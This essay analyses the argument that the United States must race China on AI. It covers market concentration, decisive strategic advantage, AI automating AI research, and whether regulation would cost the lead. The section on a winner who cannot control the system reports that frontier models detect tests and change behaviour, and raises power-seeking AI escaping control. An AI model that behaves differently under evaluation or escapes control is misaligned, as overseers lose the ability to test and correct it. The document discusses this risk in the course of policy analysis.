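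In the messaging example's terms, business customers behave as though the bonus for existing users is small and differences in taste are large. But OpenRouter attracts people who want to compare models, so its data probably overstate how open the wider market is. Demirer and colleagues' data also stop in December 2025 and exclude consumer chatbots, where OpenAI is strongest. ChatGPT had more than 900 million users in early 2026. If one AI product wins nearly the whole market, it may well be a consumer chatbot that people use out of habit.

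### Google's "no moat" memo

A Google engineer, whom Fortune (2023) named as Luke Sernau, made the best-known case against lasting dominance in an internal memo in April 2023. After someone leaked the memo on a public Discord server, Patel and Ahmad (2023) published the text in *Google "We Have No Moat, And Neither Does OpenAI"*. "Moat" is investors' slang for whatever protects a company from competition.

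Sernau wrote the memo a few weeks after the weights of Meta's LLaMA model leaked. Hobbyists were improving the model with low-rank adaptation, which trains a small set of changes instead of the whole model, often for about $100. They could share and combine these improvements, so thousands of people could build on each other's work. Sernau concluded that open models would overtake Google and OpenAI, and that customers would not pay for a restricted model when a free one was about as good.

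He was right that secrets would leak and good models would become cheap, but wrong, at least through 2025, about what customers would pay for. He also expected small models and quick, cheap improvements to beat giant training runs, but the companies that stayed at the frontier spent more on computation every year. Patel and Ahmad disagreed with the memo when they published it.

### Chips, clouds and distribution

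Even where many models compete, a few companies may dominate the chips and cloud services used to build and distribute them. Korinek and Vipra cite an estimate from February 2024 that Nvidia had 98 percent of the market for data-centre graphics processors, the chips on which most AI runs. Microsoft, Amazon and Google rent out those chips, develop chips and models of their own, and have invested in the leading startups. When Korinek and Vipra wrote, OpenAI had to buy its cloud computing from Microsoft, which was also building rival models.

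The large technology companies also control access to many customers. Google can put its model into Gmail, and Microsoft can put one into Office, where people will use it without choosing it. *Promoting AI Innovation Through Competition*, from CSET, a Georgetown University research centre, warns that incumbents with this much control can "effectively pick winners and losers" among AI companies. The economist Joshua Gans discusses a paper by Pierre Azoulay, Josh Krieger and Abhishek Nagaraj, who predict that existing large firms will win the AI market. If they are right, firms will win more because of what they already owned than because they were first with a new model.

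Goldstein and Salib agree that the chip and cloud markets look more concentrated than the model market, but note that AMD, Intel and Google are challenging Nvidia. In *Don’t Freeze the AI Race at the Starting Line*, ICLE, a think tank that opposes early intervention, describes AI as "less like a coronation than a street fight." The comparison fits the competition among developers well but has little bearing on the market for the chips they all need.

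### What a tipped market would mean for regulation

When a market is about to tip, even a short delay could do a company serious harm. In the messaging example, a lead of five users decided which app won, so a review that held up one app for a month could have given the market to the other. But a country can apply the same review to everyone who sells there, including foreign companies, so that no competitor gains an advantage. The problem remains for sales abroad and for rules on how companies build models, since foreign rivals may not have to follow them. Even when a delay harms a company, it may not harm the public, because the product that gets ahead first may not be the better one.

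Once one supplier dominates a market, the usual argument is for more regulation. A monopolist can raise prices or let quality decline, and competition law exists largely to prevent this. In a post for the Institute for New Economic Thinking, Korinek urged policymakers to "act swiftly to prevent a winner-take-all scenario." He and Vipra suggest stricter merger reviews, common technical standards that make switching easier, and rules that stop a dominant developer from favouring its own products. Customers who have no alternative also can't punish a careless supplier by leaving, and in an earlier version of their analysis, *Market Concentration Implications of Foundation Models* (2023), Korinek and Vipra called for standards of safety and reliability as well.

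Goldstein and Salib think that price controls would be a disaster for AI, because nobody can predict which technical approach will work and companies need the prospect of high profits to try many of them. Even if AI turned out to be a natural monopoly, they think the government should do nothing for now, because the industry is innovative and followers catch up quickly. In the race argument, the government must hold back for nearly the opposite reason, that the winner will be impossible to catch. Goldstein and Salib object to rules on prices and product quality, not to safety tests.

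Large technology companies have used the race argument against competition law too. *US-China AI Race* (2023), a critical account by the research group AI Now Institute, quotes notes that Mark Zuckerberg took to Congress in 2018 in case someone proposed breaking up Facebook: "break up strengthens Chinese companies." In 2021 an industry group whose members included Amazon, Apple, Google and Facebook argued that a set of antitrust bills would endanger national security. Twelve former defence officials made a similar argument in a letter, and Politico found that all of them had ties to organisations that large technology companies funded or worked with.

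The national argument is that a country gains from having the world's dominant supplier, even if its own citizens pay monopoly prices. President Biden rejected this argument in his July 2021 order on competition, which called for countering foreign monopolies through "the promotion of competition and innovation" rather than by tolerating domestic ones. At the time, China's government was tightening antitrust enforcement against its own national champions, Alibaba and Tencent.

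## Decisive strategic advantage: the claim that one country or company could dominate all others

In his book *Superintelligence* (2014), the philosopher Nick Bostrom asked whether the first project to build AI far beyond human ability could take over the world. To do so, it would need what he called a decisive strategic advantage, meaning technological and other advantages sufficient for "complete world domination." Such a lead would also let the project stop its rivals from catching up. Katja Grace's reading guide to the book, *Superintelligence 7* (2014), reduces Bostrom's answer to the condition that the leading project must be far enough ahead of the others in capability.

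The possibility of a decisive strategic advantage gives the race argument its strongest support, because the winner would gain power over its rivals without needing network effects or loyal customers. A government can weigh a lost market against the harm that a safety rule prevents, and may decide to keep the rule. But if the country could permanently lose its independence, even a small chance of that seems to justify giving up a great deal of safety.

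The idea has reached advisers to the US Congress. In 2024 the US-China Economic and Security Review Commission recommended a "Manhattan Project-like program" to acquire AGI (Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung, *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race*, 2026).

### How six months could become an unbeatable lead

Suppose a model can do much of an AI researcher's work, such as writing code, running experiments and choosing what to try next. Its developer can run thousands of copies at once, so research speeds up and the next model arrives sooner. That model is a better researcher, so the one after it arrives sooner still. A rival goes through the same stages later, but by the time it reaches the first, the leader is progressing faster, so a small lead in time becomes a large lead in capability.

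Bostrom expressed the speed of this process as a fraction:

rate of improvement = design effort ÷ difficulty of further improvement

Automating research increases the effort that goes into it, because AI adds its work to that of people. Research may also become more difficult as the easy ideas are used up. Progress accelerates only if effort grows faster than difficulty.

The size of the lead depends heavily on which of the two developers improves faster. If both double their capability every four months and one is six months ahead, the leader stays one and a half doublings ahead, or about 2.8 times as capable (2^(6 ÷ 4)), for as long as both keep up that pace. Four months is realistic for at least one measure. The Next Web's *Anthropic says Claude writes 80% of its own code* reports that the length of tasks AI can finish on its own, as tracked by METR, a nonprofit that tests AI systems,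 has been doubling about every four months.

Suppose each doubling takes 10 percent less time than the one before. The doublings take 4 months, then 3.6, then 3.24, and their total never reaches 40 months. As the leader approaches month 40, the ratio grows without limit. If each doubling instead takes 10 percent longer, the ratio shrinks. In all three columns below, the follower repeats the leader's path six months later.

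| Months since the leader started | Ratio if doublings get 10% slower | Ratio if doublings always take 4 months | Ratio if doublings get 10% faster |
|---|---|---|---|
| 6 | 2.8 | 2.8 | 2.9 |
| 12 | 2.4 | 2.8 | 3.6 |
| 24 | 2.0 | 2.8 | 8.1 |
| 30 | 1.9 | 2.8 | 22 |
| 36 | 1.8 | 2.8 | 415 |
| 39 | 1.8 | 2.8 | about 360,000 |

No real system could follow the last column to its end, and nobody can measure capability on a single scale that converts into military power. But the calculation shows that the claim requires the growth rate to keep rising for long enough to turn a lead into dominance. Steady exponential growth, however fast, only preserves the ratio between the leader's capability and its rivals'.

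In a similar example from Bostrom, one project enters the final stretch six months ahead of another. Each takes nine months to reach the point where the AI drives most of its own improvement, and three more to reach superintelligence. The leader therefore reaches superintelligence three months before the follower reaches the first point.

### What Aschenbrenner and Amodei want

Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, gave the best-known statement of this view in *Situational Awareness*, a series of essays published in June 2024. He expects hundreds of millions of automated researchers to compress a decade of progress in algorithms into a year or less. He compares the military consequences to the Gulf War of 1991, when a coalition with a technological lead of a few decades destroyed Iraq's forces with few losses of its own. He thinks a lead of a year or two in superintelligence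 could be just as decisive.

Aschenbrenner does not conclude that the government should leave AI companies alone. He wants them to guard their models and research much more tightly, and he expects the government to eventually take charge of the effort. He also values a comfortable lead because it would give the United States time to make the technology safe.

Dario Amodei of Anthropic proposed an "entente strategy" in his essay *Machines of Loving Grace* (October 2024). A coalition of democracies would seek a clear advantage in powerful AI, "even just a temporary one," by securing its supply chain, building quickly and keeping chips and chipmaking equipment from adversaries. It would use AI to gain military superiority and offer a share of the benefits to any country that supported its aims. More countries would join, until even the coalition's worst adversaries were better off accepting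 the offer than competing.

This plan requires less of a lead than Bostrom's concept does, because the advantage needs to last only until the others agree to terms. They must still believe that the coalition could defeat them. By September 2026 Amodei was also calling for developers to coordinate on slowing down. Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* says the company expects its figures to change if that happens.

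### How much AI research AI now does

Anthropic's model Claude led about 26 percent of the company's AI research and development in August 2026, up from less than 1 percent in February, according to IT之家's *Anthropic：Claude已主导26%内部AI研发工作* (2026), a Chinese news report. "Led" means roughly that Claude did most of a task from high-level instructions while people supervised. Claude was at least a collaborator in more than 90 percent of the work, but it did none of the work entirely on its own.

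To get these numbers, Anthropic drew about 15,000 tasks from its internal records and sorted them into categories. Claude then investigated how staff carried out each kind of task, and a separate copy of Claude rated the degree of automation. If Claude's ratings are biased in favor of AI models, they would inflate the result, but that bias would have to have grown much larger since February to explain the whole increase.

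Choosing the next experiment is harder to automate than writing code. Anthropic tested this by giving Claude difficult moments from real research sessions and comparing its choice of next step with the human researcher's. The Next Web reported that Claude's choice matched the researcher's 51 percent of the time in November 2025 and 64 percent in April 2026.

For *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), METR's staff examined internal data on released and unreleased models and interviewed about 15 Anthropic employees over 11 weeks. They estimated that Anthropic was improving its models about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025, but would not have been surprised by any multiple from 1.3 to 3. They tentatively attributed about 80 percent of this acceleration to AI.

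Much of the evidence comes from tasks with clear answers. Lorica (2026) notes in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* that the estimate falls to 1.4 when METR includes other companies' models. Anthropic also redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative, to remove "confidential information that could accelerate other AI developers," so readers have to take part of the conclusion on trust. The redactions suggest that Anthropic considers its lead worth protecting and doubts that the lead would survive if this information were published.

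Five days later, the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group known for its "AI 2027" scenario, brought its forecasts forward. In *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) calculate that if METR is right, AI alone makes progress 1.7 times as fast, five months earlier than in their scenario. Unless developers deliberately slow down, all of them now expect a "superhuman AI researcher" in 2027, meaning AI so good that a company would rather lose all its human researchers than go without it. Before the update, the most bullish of them gave only even odds of this happening before 2029. The forecast relies heavily on METR's estimate, so the two are not independent evidence.

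The first half of the mechanism is therefore already at work, since AI does a growing share of AI research and the research is going faster. The second half requires the acceleration to continue. If the doubling time fell once from four months to two and stayed there, the ratio for a six-month lead would rise from 2.8 to 8 and then stop growing. For a three-month lead, close to the gap between the best closed and open-weight models in December 2026, it would rise from 1.7 to 2.8. METR saw no obvious bottleneck to further acceleration over the next year, but we cannot tell from one year of faster progress which column of the table AI will follow.

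Followers speed up too, partly because they can rent the leader's released models, though not its unreleased ones, for their own research. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, points out that the acceleration is much harder to see in public models alone. Comparisons of public models could therefore miss a widening lead.

Because this process runs inside the company, a government review before public release need not slow it. Staff can keep using the new model for research while the government tests it. But limits on internal use would slow the process directly.

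### Chips, factories and stolen models

In Grace's guide, the AI researcher Paul Christiano objects that new technologies usually spread. A small group with better technology still does less research than the rest of the world combined, unless its advantage is enormous. He estimated that a team with a $1 billion budget would need to become about 10,000 times more productive to outcompete everyone else. By the same arithmetic, a company with $100 billion would need to become 100 times more productive, which is less far-fetched but still far beyond any productivity gain METR measured.

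Christiano also thought that someone with an army would probably seize the assets of a company on its way to dominating the economy. Bostrom expected governments to nationalise any project they believed was close to success. A company could gain a decisive advantage only if its own government failed to notice in time or chose not to act, so the claim is more plausible for countries than for companies.

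Arbel and Tokson doubt that growth will keep accelerating, because diminishing returns are normal in technology. They expect hardware, industrial capacity and electricity to become the limiting factors, and China may have the advantage in some of these. Even a brilliant weapon design must go through procurement and production, a point that Rendall and colleagues attribute to the political scientist James Fearon and the defence analyst Paul Scharre.

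Defenders of the claim can reply that such limits may arrive too late. In the accelerating column, the leader is eight times as capable after two years, and a shortage of electricity in the third year would not undo whatever it had done by then. But if both sides eventually reach the same ceiling, the follower closes the gap about six months after the leader gets there. The leader's advantage is therefore temporary unless it uses those months to disable its rival. Arbel and Tokson argue that "winning" would have to mean conquering China, destroying its ability to do AI research or threatening it into permanent submission, and they ask politicians who want that to say so.

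Theft could close the gap sooner. The more a lead depends on one automated researcher, the more of it a rival can erase by stealing a single copy, though the rival would still need enough chips to run thousands of copies. Bostrom thought leaks might become rarer as AI replaced staff, because competitors would have no disgruntled employees to hire or bribe. Until then, keeping the lead requires good security, which also slows researchers down. Even people who care only about winning therefore have reason to accept some rules that slow their work.

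### Nuclear weapons and the temptation to strike first

The United States held a similar technological lead when it had the only atomic bombs, for about four years after 1945. It did not come to dominate the Soviet Union, although it had few bombs at first and chose not to use them for that purpose. Today's rival, China, has nuclear weapons of its own. To dominate China completely, the United States would have to be confident of stopping nearly all of them, since a few surviving missiles could destroy several cities.

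Aschenbrenner thinks superintelligence might make it possible to disarm a nuclear rival, using sensors that find submarines and mobile launchers, swarms of tiny drones that sabotage them, and much better missile defence. Fearon argues that countermeasures could defeat these methods and that even a superintelligence would struggle to overcome those countermeasures. Arbel and Tokson add that many of China's nuclear systems are not networked, so hackers cannot easily reach them. Nobody can settle this dispute by experiment. A lead that fell short of disarming China could still help a great deal with espionage, cyberattacks or a conventional war over Taiwan, but these advantages are much smaller than the dominance that makes the argument so powerful.

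In *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025), Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang argue that states will sabotage any rival's attempt to dominate through AI, first with cyberattacks and, if necessary, by bombing data centres. They call this "mutual assured AI malfunction," by analogy with nuclear deterrence. Schmidt had chaired the commission that told Americans in 2021 that they must win the AI competition. If he and his co-authors are right, a country that openly raced to build superintelligence would provoke its rivals into stopping it by force or sabotage.

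Rendall and colleagues are less sure that anyone would attack. Political leaders may dismiss superintelligence as science fiction, cyberattacks might not do enough damage, and it is hard to imagine the United States or China bombing a nuclear-armed country over seemingly harmless research. They think the danger would be greatest if one side could see that the other's AI was improving itself very rapidly, and they note that the United States was prepared to risk nuclear war in the Cuban missile crisis. The claim therefore has a problem whether or not the rival believes in a decisive advantage, because a rival that doesn't has less reason to race for one and a rival that does has a reason to strike before the leader gets there.

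In *The Manhattan Trap*, Katzke and Futerman (2024) accept that superintelligence would give a decisive military advantage and that states put survival first. They argue from these premises that a race would heighten the risks of a great-power war, of losing control of the AI and of undermining liberal democracy. In their view, the two countries face a trust dilemma, in which each side would most like neither to race, and races only for fear that the other will. Arms races are often described instead as a prisoner's dilemma, in which each side does better by racing whatever the other does. In a trust dilemma, each side needs to be convinced of the other's restraint, which is easier than changing what it wants.

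Their conclusion depends on what the leaders believe. A leader confident of winning safely would prefer victory to mutual restraint, and the situation would be a prisoner's dilemma again. Restraint is also hard to verify, because inspectors can't count AI capabilities as they count missiles. But Rendall and colleagues judge that China does not yet appear bent on racing to superintelligence. That makes restraint easier to agree on and weakens the claim that America has no choice but to race.

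### A winner who cannot control the system

The winner's AI might not do what the winner wants, though both sides of the debate have so far assumed that it would. Developers train models by rewarding behaviour they approve of, which doesn't tell them why a model behaves that way or what it will do in a new situation. Rendall and colleagues note that frontier models can often detect tests and sometimes change their behaviour in response. In a 2023 survey they cite, 40 percent of AI researchers saw at least an even chance that power-seeking AI would emerge by 2043. If a superintelligence escaped control, it might gain the decisive advantage itself, and the country that built it would lose along with everyone else.

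Supporters of a race reply that somebody will build the system anyway, so a careful country should build it first. This is a serious argument if the rival is close behind and more reckless. But it justifies a lead only as a means of being careful, which takes time. A country with a six-month lead can use four months for testing and still finish first. If it refuses to give up any of its lead, the lead does not improve safety.

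A small chance of irreversible loss is a reason for caution as well as for racing. The race argument relies on the idea that even an unlikely defeat by China would be bad enough to justify avoiding delay. The same reasoning applies to an unlikely loss of control over AI, which would be just as permanent and which haste makes more likely. To weigh the two risks, a government needs to estimate each one and how much a particular rule would change it.

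## The argument for speed over oversight, premise by premise

Politicians who make the race argument seldom give such estimates. In February 2025 Vice President JD Vance told a summit in Paris that too much regulation "could kill a transformative industry just as it's taking off." That May, Senator Ted Cruz announced a hearing called "Winning the AI Race" by saying America should beat China through innovation, "not saddle AI developers with European-style regulations" (quoted in Abiri). When the Chinese model Kimi K3 topped coding leaderboards in July 2026, David Sacks said it showed "how you lose the AI race" and warned about American regulation (Constantin 2026, *Trump's AI advisor says Kimi K3 shows*).

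All three leave most of their reasoning unstated. Written out in full, it has five premises:

1. A rival is racing for the same prize.
2. Whoever gets there first gains a lasting advantage.
3. Oversight slows the leader down.
4. It slows the leader enough to lose the lead.
5. Losing would be worse than the harms that oversight prevents.

Therefore the government should keep oversight to a minimum until the race is won.

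The conclusion depends on all of these premises. If nobody else wants the prize, delay only postpones winning it. If a lead doesn't last, a country that comes second can catch up. If a rule doesn't slow developers, or slows them by less than their lead, the country can have the rule and still win. And if the rule prevents something worse than defeat, the country should keep it even if that means losing.

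The argument also requires all five premises to be true. If each is 80 percent likely and they are independent, the chance that all five are true is about 33 percent (0.8⁵). A defender can fairly reply that a one-in-three chance of national defeat is enough to worry about, but the argument then becomes a weighing of risks, in which oversight may sometimes be the better choice.

Abiri divides the same reasoning into three assumptions. The "durable lead" assumption is that a period of fast, unregulated development creates a lead that rivals can't quickly close. The "low drag" assumption, despite its name, is that rules take enough time or money to matter in the race. The "net security benefit" assumption is that a country gains more security from being first than it loses through hasty deployment.

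The low-drag assumption combines two claims: that rules slow companies down, and that companies lose something important as a result. Each needs separate evidence, because a study can show the first without showing the second. Abiri also includes no assumption about the rival, and tries to show that the argument fails even if the race is real. Granting that the race is real makes the criticism harder to dismiss, but that premise is far from certain.

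### Is China racing for the same prize?

In its advice to the White House, OpenAI described "a Chinese Communist Party determined to overtake us by 2030." Chinese leaders do talk about AI as a contest. Xi Jinping told the Politburo in 2018 to occupy the high ground in core AI technologies, and in April 2025 he urged officials to master advanced chips and basic software. Transformer acknowledges that the chief executives of DeepSeek, Zhipu AI and Alibaba have said they want to build AGI.

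But a government can want to lead in AI without wanting to build a superintelligence first. China's AI+ plan, its most comprehensive national strategy for the technology, doesn't mention AGI or superintelligence. Its purpose is to spread AI across industries, mainly to strengthen the economy and cope with demographic change. In the Five-Year Plan of March 2026, the government says only that it will "explore development paths for general artificial intelligence." The usual Chinese term for AGI translates more directly as "general-purpose artificial intelligence," which suggests a widely useful tool.

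Spending is better evidence of intentions than vocabulary. Beijing has made no concerted move to pool the country's computing power in one project, which a state-led attempt at AGI would require. Transformer reports that Zhipu had raised around $2 billion, while Microsoft alone had put $13 billion into OpenAI. Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution says that Chinese developers are racing on efficiency, adoption and the use of AI in physical products because of government policy and the constraints on the industry. Those constraints make low spending weaker evidence of intentions, because a company that can't buy enough chips will spend less on AGI whatever it wants, and might spend more if the shortage ended.

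China's aims could also change. Leopold Aschenbrenner expects the Communist Party to recognize the importance of AGI as progress continues. Arbel and Tokson accept that this could happen but partly blame the race argument itself. If each side treats the other's investment as a threat and responds by investing more, people who believed in the race will have helped to start it. At an AI conference in Shanghai in 2025, a Chinese participant complained that the first line of America's AI Action Plan, about global dominance, had made it very hard for people in China to argue for safety rules.

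China already had binding rules on generative AI when Sacks complained that Biden's order on AI ignored whether China would do the same and added, "Obviously not." Its Interim Measures, issued in July 2023, three months before Biden signed the order, require companies that offer generative AI to the public to undergo security assessments, register their algorithms and keep the output in line with "core socialist values."

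Chinese officials had softened the measures before issuing them. They dropped a general requirement to get a licence in advance and an unrealistic demand that everything a model produced be true and accurate. Reuters judged the final version "far less onerous" than the draft and reported that it applied only to products offered to the public. A Chinese laboratory can therefore train a model and use it for research without waiting for approval.

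The evidence is mixed on how much the measures slow Chinese companies. Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, a critic of the race argument, calls them "quite heavy-handed" and notes that Baidu had to delay its ERNIE Bot for roughly six months while regulators assessed it. But eleven companies had approval within a month of the measures taking effect, and regulators had registered 346 services by March 2025. Abiri says most leading models won approval within weeks once the paperwork was standard. The law professor Angela Huyue Zhang considers China's approach deliberately lenient and thinks it may give Chinese companies a short-term advantage over American and European ones. All of this is consistent with a government that cares much more about what chatbots tell the public than about what laboratories do in private.

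China may be moving towards stricter rules. Its economic planning agency said on November 3, 2026 that the country would speed up AI legislation and set safety standards for the whole life cycle of AI systems, according to the Chinese news site ifeng. In the same month, an essay in *Qiushi*, the Communist Party's theory journal, warned that frontier models already show signs of escaping human constraints and that an intelligence explosion could threaten human survival. Matt Sheehan of the Carnegie Endowment called this the strongest language on existential risk to appear in such an authoritative outlet.

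However, the announcement does not have the force of law, and the State Council's 2017 plan had already scheduled AI laws for 2025. The *Qiushi* essay is also ambiguous evidence about the race, because leaders who believe an intelligence explosion is possible have reason both to prevent one and to make sure that America doesn't achieve one alone.

The argument works only if all five premises are about the same prize. If the prize is worldwide use of a country's technology, China is certainly a competitor, but a lead might not last, and losing it would mostly hurt American companies. If the prize is superintelligence, a lead is more likely to last and losing would be far worse, but there is less evidence that China's government is trying to win it.

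### Does oversight slow developers down?

Kimi K3 is poor evidence on this question, although Sacks used it to warn about regulation. *Trump Sees Race Against China as Key Issue on AI Regulation* (Romoser, McGraw and Ramkumar, 2026) describes the administration's strategy as one of minimal regulation, and Kimi K3's developer caught up with American companies while that strategy was in place. Others drew different lessons from the model. The investor Vinod Khosla blamed immigration policy, and Gary Marcus, a frequent critic of the industry, questioned the trillion dollars that American companies were spending on AI.

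Economists have measured the effect of regulation more carefully in other industries. When a French company reaches 50 employees, it must set up a works council and a health and safety committee, among other duties. In *The Impact of Regulation on Innovation*, Aghion, Bergeaud and Van Reenen used this threshold to study how labour law affects invention. Larger companies are more likely to hold patents, but the economists found that this likelihood dips just below 50 employees.

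To test whether the law was responsible, Aghion and colleagues looked at companies whose export markets had suddenly grown. This growth usually led companies to innovate more, but those just below the threshold responded much less, apparently because they did not want to grow into the extra legal obligations. Using a model fitted to these patterns, Aghion and colleagues estimate that the regulation has the same effect as a 2.6 percent tax on profits and lowers innovation in the whole economy by 5.7 percent, enough to cut annual growth from 1.7 to 1.6 percent.

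The loss was confined to minor inventions, and the regulation had no measurable effect on the most cited tenth of patents. A company willing to take on the duties at all may as well attempt something big. *Regulation chills minor (but not radical) technological innovations* (2021), by the same economists, adds that the rules could still be worthwhile if people value job security highly enough.

Frontier developers can't stay small to avoid a law, as those French companies did. If a law starts at training runs of 10²⁶ operations, OpenAI can't stay below that threshold and remain at the frontier, though a smaller developer might well stop just short of it. The French result can therefore help lawmakers decide where a rule should begin, but 5.7 percent is not an estimate of how much an AI law would slow Anthropic or Google.

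Studies of labour law have produced conflicting results on how job protection affects innovation. Griffith and Macartney, cited by Aghion and colleagues, compared countries and found that job protection reduced radical innovation but not minor improvements. Acharya, Baghai and Subramanian found that it encouraged innovation, since employees who are hard to dismiss have less to fear from an employer who wants to exploit their ideas.

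The EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), which took effect in 2018, is a closer comparison for AI. *GDPR and the Lost Generation of Innovative Apps* (Janssen, Kesler and colleagues, 2022) examined 4.1 million apps in Google's app store and found that the law drove out about a third of available apps and halved the arrival of new ones. The effect is large, but many apps come from small developers, for whom a fixed legal cost can exceed everything the app earns. The result may carry over to a startup that builds a product on someone else's model, but it is weak evidence about a company that can afford to train its own frontier model.

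Vance told Europeans in 2025 that they were "late to the race" because of their digital regulations, as The Regulatory Review's *Do Digital Regulations Hinder Innovation?* recounts. In *The False Choice Between Digital Regulation and Innovation*, Columbia law professor Bradford (2024) disputes the view that strict digital rules inevitably hold back innovation. She accepts that the rules impose real costs, especially on small companies, but blames Europe's lag mainly on shallow and fragmented capital markets, harsh bankruptcy rules, restrictive immigration policy and inflexible labour markets.

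Regulation is also partly responsible for inflexible labour markets, and it is the kind of regulation that Aghion and colleagues found costly. Bradford's reply therefore defends digital rules, not regulation in general. It also concerns the gap between two continents. A rule could explain almost none of that gap and still slow a particular company by a few percent, which might matter in a close race.

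Abiri goes further than Bradford and argues that well-designed rules can speed up innovation. Britain's financial regulator lets new companies test products under supervision in a "regulatory sandbox." Participants raised 15 percent more funding and got their authorisation 40 percent faster than usual. But financial companies need authorisation anyway, so the sandbox was faster than ordinary regulation, not faster than no regulation. Abiri also attributes Tesla's rise to California's zero-emission mandate, which created demand for what Tesla sold. A duty to test AI models would help their developers in a similar way only if it made customers trust the models more.

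Estimates of what AI laws cost are rough. *Red Teaming AI Policy* (2025) cites one estimate that bringing some systems into line with the EU's AI Act could cost up to €400,000, and another that compliance could raise development costs by as much as 17 percent. The 17 percent figure dates from 2021, before the EU had written its rules for general-purpose models.

For a frontier developer, the two figures imply very different compliance costs. Training programmes at the frontier cost hundreds of millions of dollars in 2026, according to *Sovereign by necessity* (2026). For a $400 million programme, €400,000 is about 0.1 percent of the cost, while 17 percent would be $68 million. The small figure is realistic if compliance is mostly paperwork, which takes about as long for a large model as for a small one. The cost could approach the large figure if a law required extensive tests on expensive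 chips.

A rule can also cost a company money without slowing its research, since a company with billions of dollars can hire more lawyers. A rule slows the company only if it uses up something scarce, such as chips or experienced researchers' time. Defenders of the race argument have a reasonable point here, because the people best able to test a frontier model are often the ones who would otherwise be improving the next one.

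AI may reduce this burden. *Computational Compliance for AI Regulation* (2026) argues that people will be unable to check fast-changing systems by hand at any price, and that developers will need software to do it. If such software works, the automation that speeds up AI research will also speed up compliance.

Companies' statements may not accurately reflect the burden of regulation, because a company that wants to avoid a rule has an incentive to overstate that burden. Sam Altman told Congress in 2023 that regulation was "essential," and fifteen months later he was lobbying against what the AI Now Institute calls a minor safety provision, though he could consistently want regulation in general and oppose that particular rule.

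### How much delay would lose the lead?

In June 2026 Sacks said that the United States was only six to nine months ahead of China and could lose this lead through overregulation (Moriarty, 2026, *Ex-White House ‘AI czar’ warns US could lose AI race to China*). His estimate is two to three times Raschka's later estimate of 93 days. Whether a rule could eliminate such a lead depends on whether it delays the leader once or slows all its progress.

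A 30-day review before release, the kind of rule at issue in the US review order of 2026, delays the leader by at most one month, so a six-month lead becomes five months. If every later model also waits 30 days, the delays don't accumulate. The tenth model comes out 30 days late, like the first, because the developer was working on it while the government examined the ninth. Work inside the developer's own laboratory may not be delayed at all.

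A lasting slowdown does add up. Suppose a rule makes the leader 5 percent slower than its rival, so that it makes 95 percent of a month's progress every month. It then loses a twentieth of a month each month, and we can calculate how long its lead will last:

months until the lead is gone = lead in months ÷ slowdown

For a six-month lead and a 5 percent slowdown, this gives 6 ÷ 0.05 = 120 months, or 10 years. The table also includes a three-month lead, which is close to Raschka's estimate.

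| Effect of the rule on the leader | 3-month lead | 6-month lead | 9-month lead |
|---|---|---|---|
| One 30-day delay | 2 months remain | 5 months remain | 8 months remain |
| Progress 5 percent slower | gone after 5 years | gone after 10 years | gone after 15 years |
| Progress 20 percent slower | gone after 15 months | gone after 2½ years | gone after 3¾ years |

A badly designed review can cause a lasting slowdown. Suppose a developer needs four months to build each model and may not start the next until the government has approved the last one. A 30-day review then stretches each cycle from four months to five, which makes progress 20 percent slower. The developer loses a month every cycle, so a six-month lead is gone in two and a half years. If the developer could work on the next model during the review, the delay would be only one month in total.

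The best reply to the table from defenders of the race argument is probably that small rules add up. Even if no single rule slows a developer by 20 percent, four that each slow it by 5 percent would come close. A lobbyist quoted by Arbel and Tokson makes a similar complaint about American law, that a "fractured, state-by-state system will only slow us down." This is a reason to coordinate the rules or to measure the combined delay. It would be a reason to have no rules only if nobody could do either.

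Reviews can take much longer than 30 days. Abiri argues that a well-funded regulator with fixed deadlines can work faster, citing the US Food and Drug Administration, which cut its median review time for new drugs from 26.6 months to about 9.9 months after Congress made drug companies pay fees towards the cost. But 9.9 months is longer than the lead Sacks claims. If America reviewed its AI models as slowly as its drugs and China reviewed none, the best model on the market would usually be Chinese, even if American laboratories had better ones waiting for approval.

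The calculation assumes that the rival follows no rules and advances at a constant speed, and that the leader would advance at that same speed without the rule. If the rival is already catching up, the lead disappears sooner. For example, a rival that gains one month a year would erase a six-month lead in six years, or in three years and nine months if the rule also slowed the leader by 5 percent.

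Other departures from these assumptions favour the leader. If both countries impose equally slow reviews, neither falls behind. A rival that depends on copying will slow down when the leader does, because there is less to copy. China's experience suggests that a country can stay competitive despite a delay to one of its companies. Baidu's chatbot waited about six months for approval in 2023, yet between January 2024 and February 2025 Chinese developers closed most of the measured gap with American models.

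If progress accelerates, the race can have something like a finish line, and the winner is whoever reaches it first. In the earlier example of doublings that get 10 percent faster, the leader approaches unlimited growth at month 40 and its follower at month 46. A rule that stops the leader's research for one month delays its arrival to month 41, and one that slows it by 5 percent from the start delays it to month 42 (40 ÷ 0.95). The leader still wins in both cases. With a 20 percent slowdown, it arrives at month 50 and loses. The two would arrive together if the rule slowed the leader by about 13 percent.

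Near the end of such a race, losing even one month of research greatly reduces the leader's advantage. At month 36, the leader in this example is 415 times as capable as its follower. A one-month pause in its research would have reduced that to about 96 times. Anyone who expects this kind of growth therefore has a good reason to resist rules that interrupt research, but much less reason to resist a review that only delays public release.

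### Which loss would be worse?

Pete Hegseth, the US defence secretary, has stated the last premise more openly than most, saying that "the risks of not moving fast enough outweigh the risks of imperfect alignment," meaning the risk that an AI system will not do what its makers intend. Vance has warned that if America paused AI development for safety, "we could find ourselves all enslaved to P.R.C.-mediated A.I." Trump says that "whoever wins AI wins."

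They also tend to think the dangers of AI are exaggerated. Trump told reporters in September 2026 that critics were "bringing up things that won't happen." Sacks said in an interview that month, "I think this is becoming a panic," as CBS News' *It's up to AI developers to ensure their tech is safe* reported. If they are right about the dangers, oversight prevents little harm, and even a small risk of losing could outweigh that benefit.

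The heads of the companies expected to win the race disagree, at least about the dangers. A day before Trump's remark, Dario Amodei, Sam Altman, Elon Musk and Demis Hassabis all supported a coordinated slowdown, according to Romoser and colleagues. Their companies could lose a great deal by falling behind, so they probably did not make this judgement lightly. But they wanted their competitors to slow down too. In 2023 Amodei warned Congress of grave threats to national security from AI within two or three years, but in the same testimony opposed an American pause, arguing that it would hand power to adversaries.

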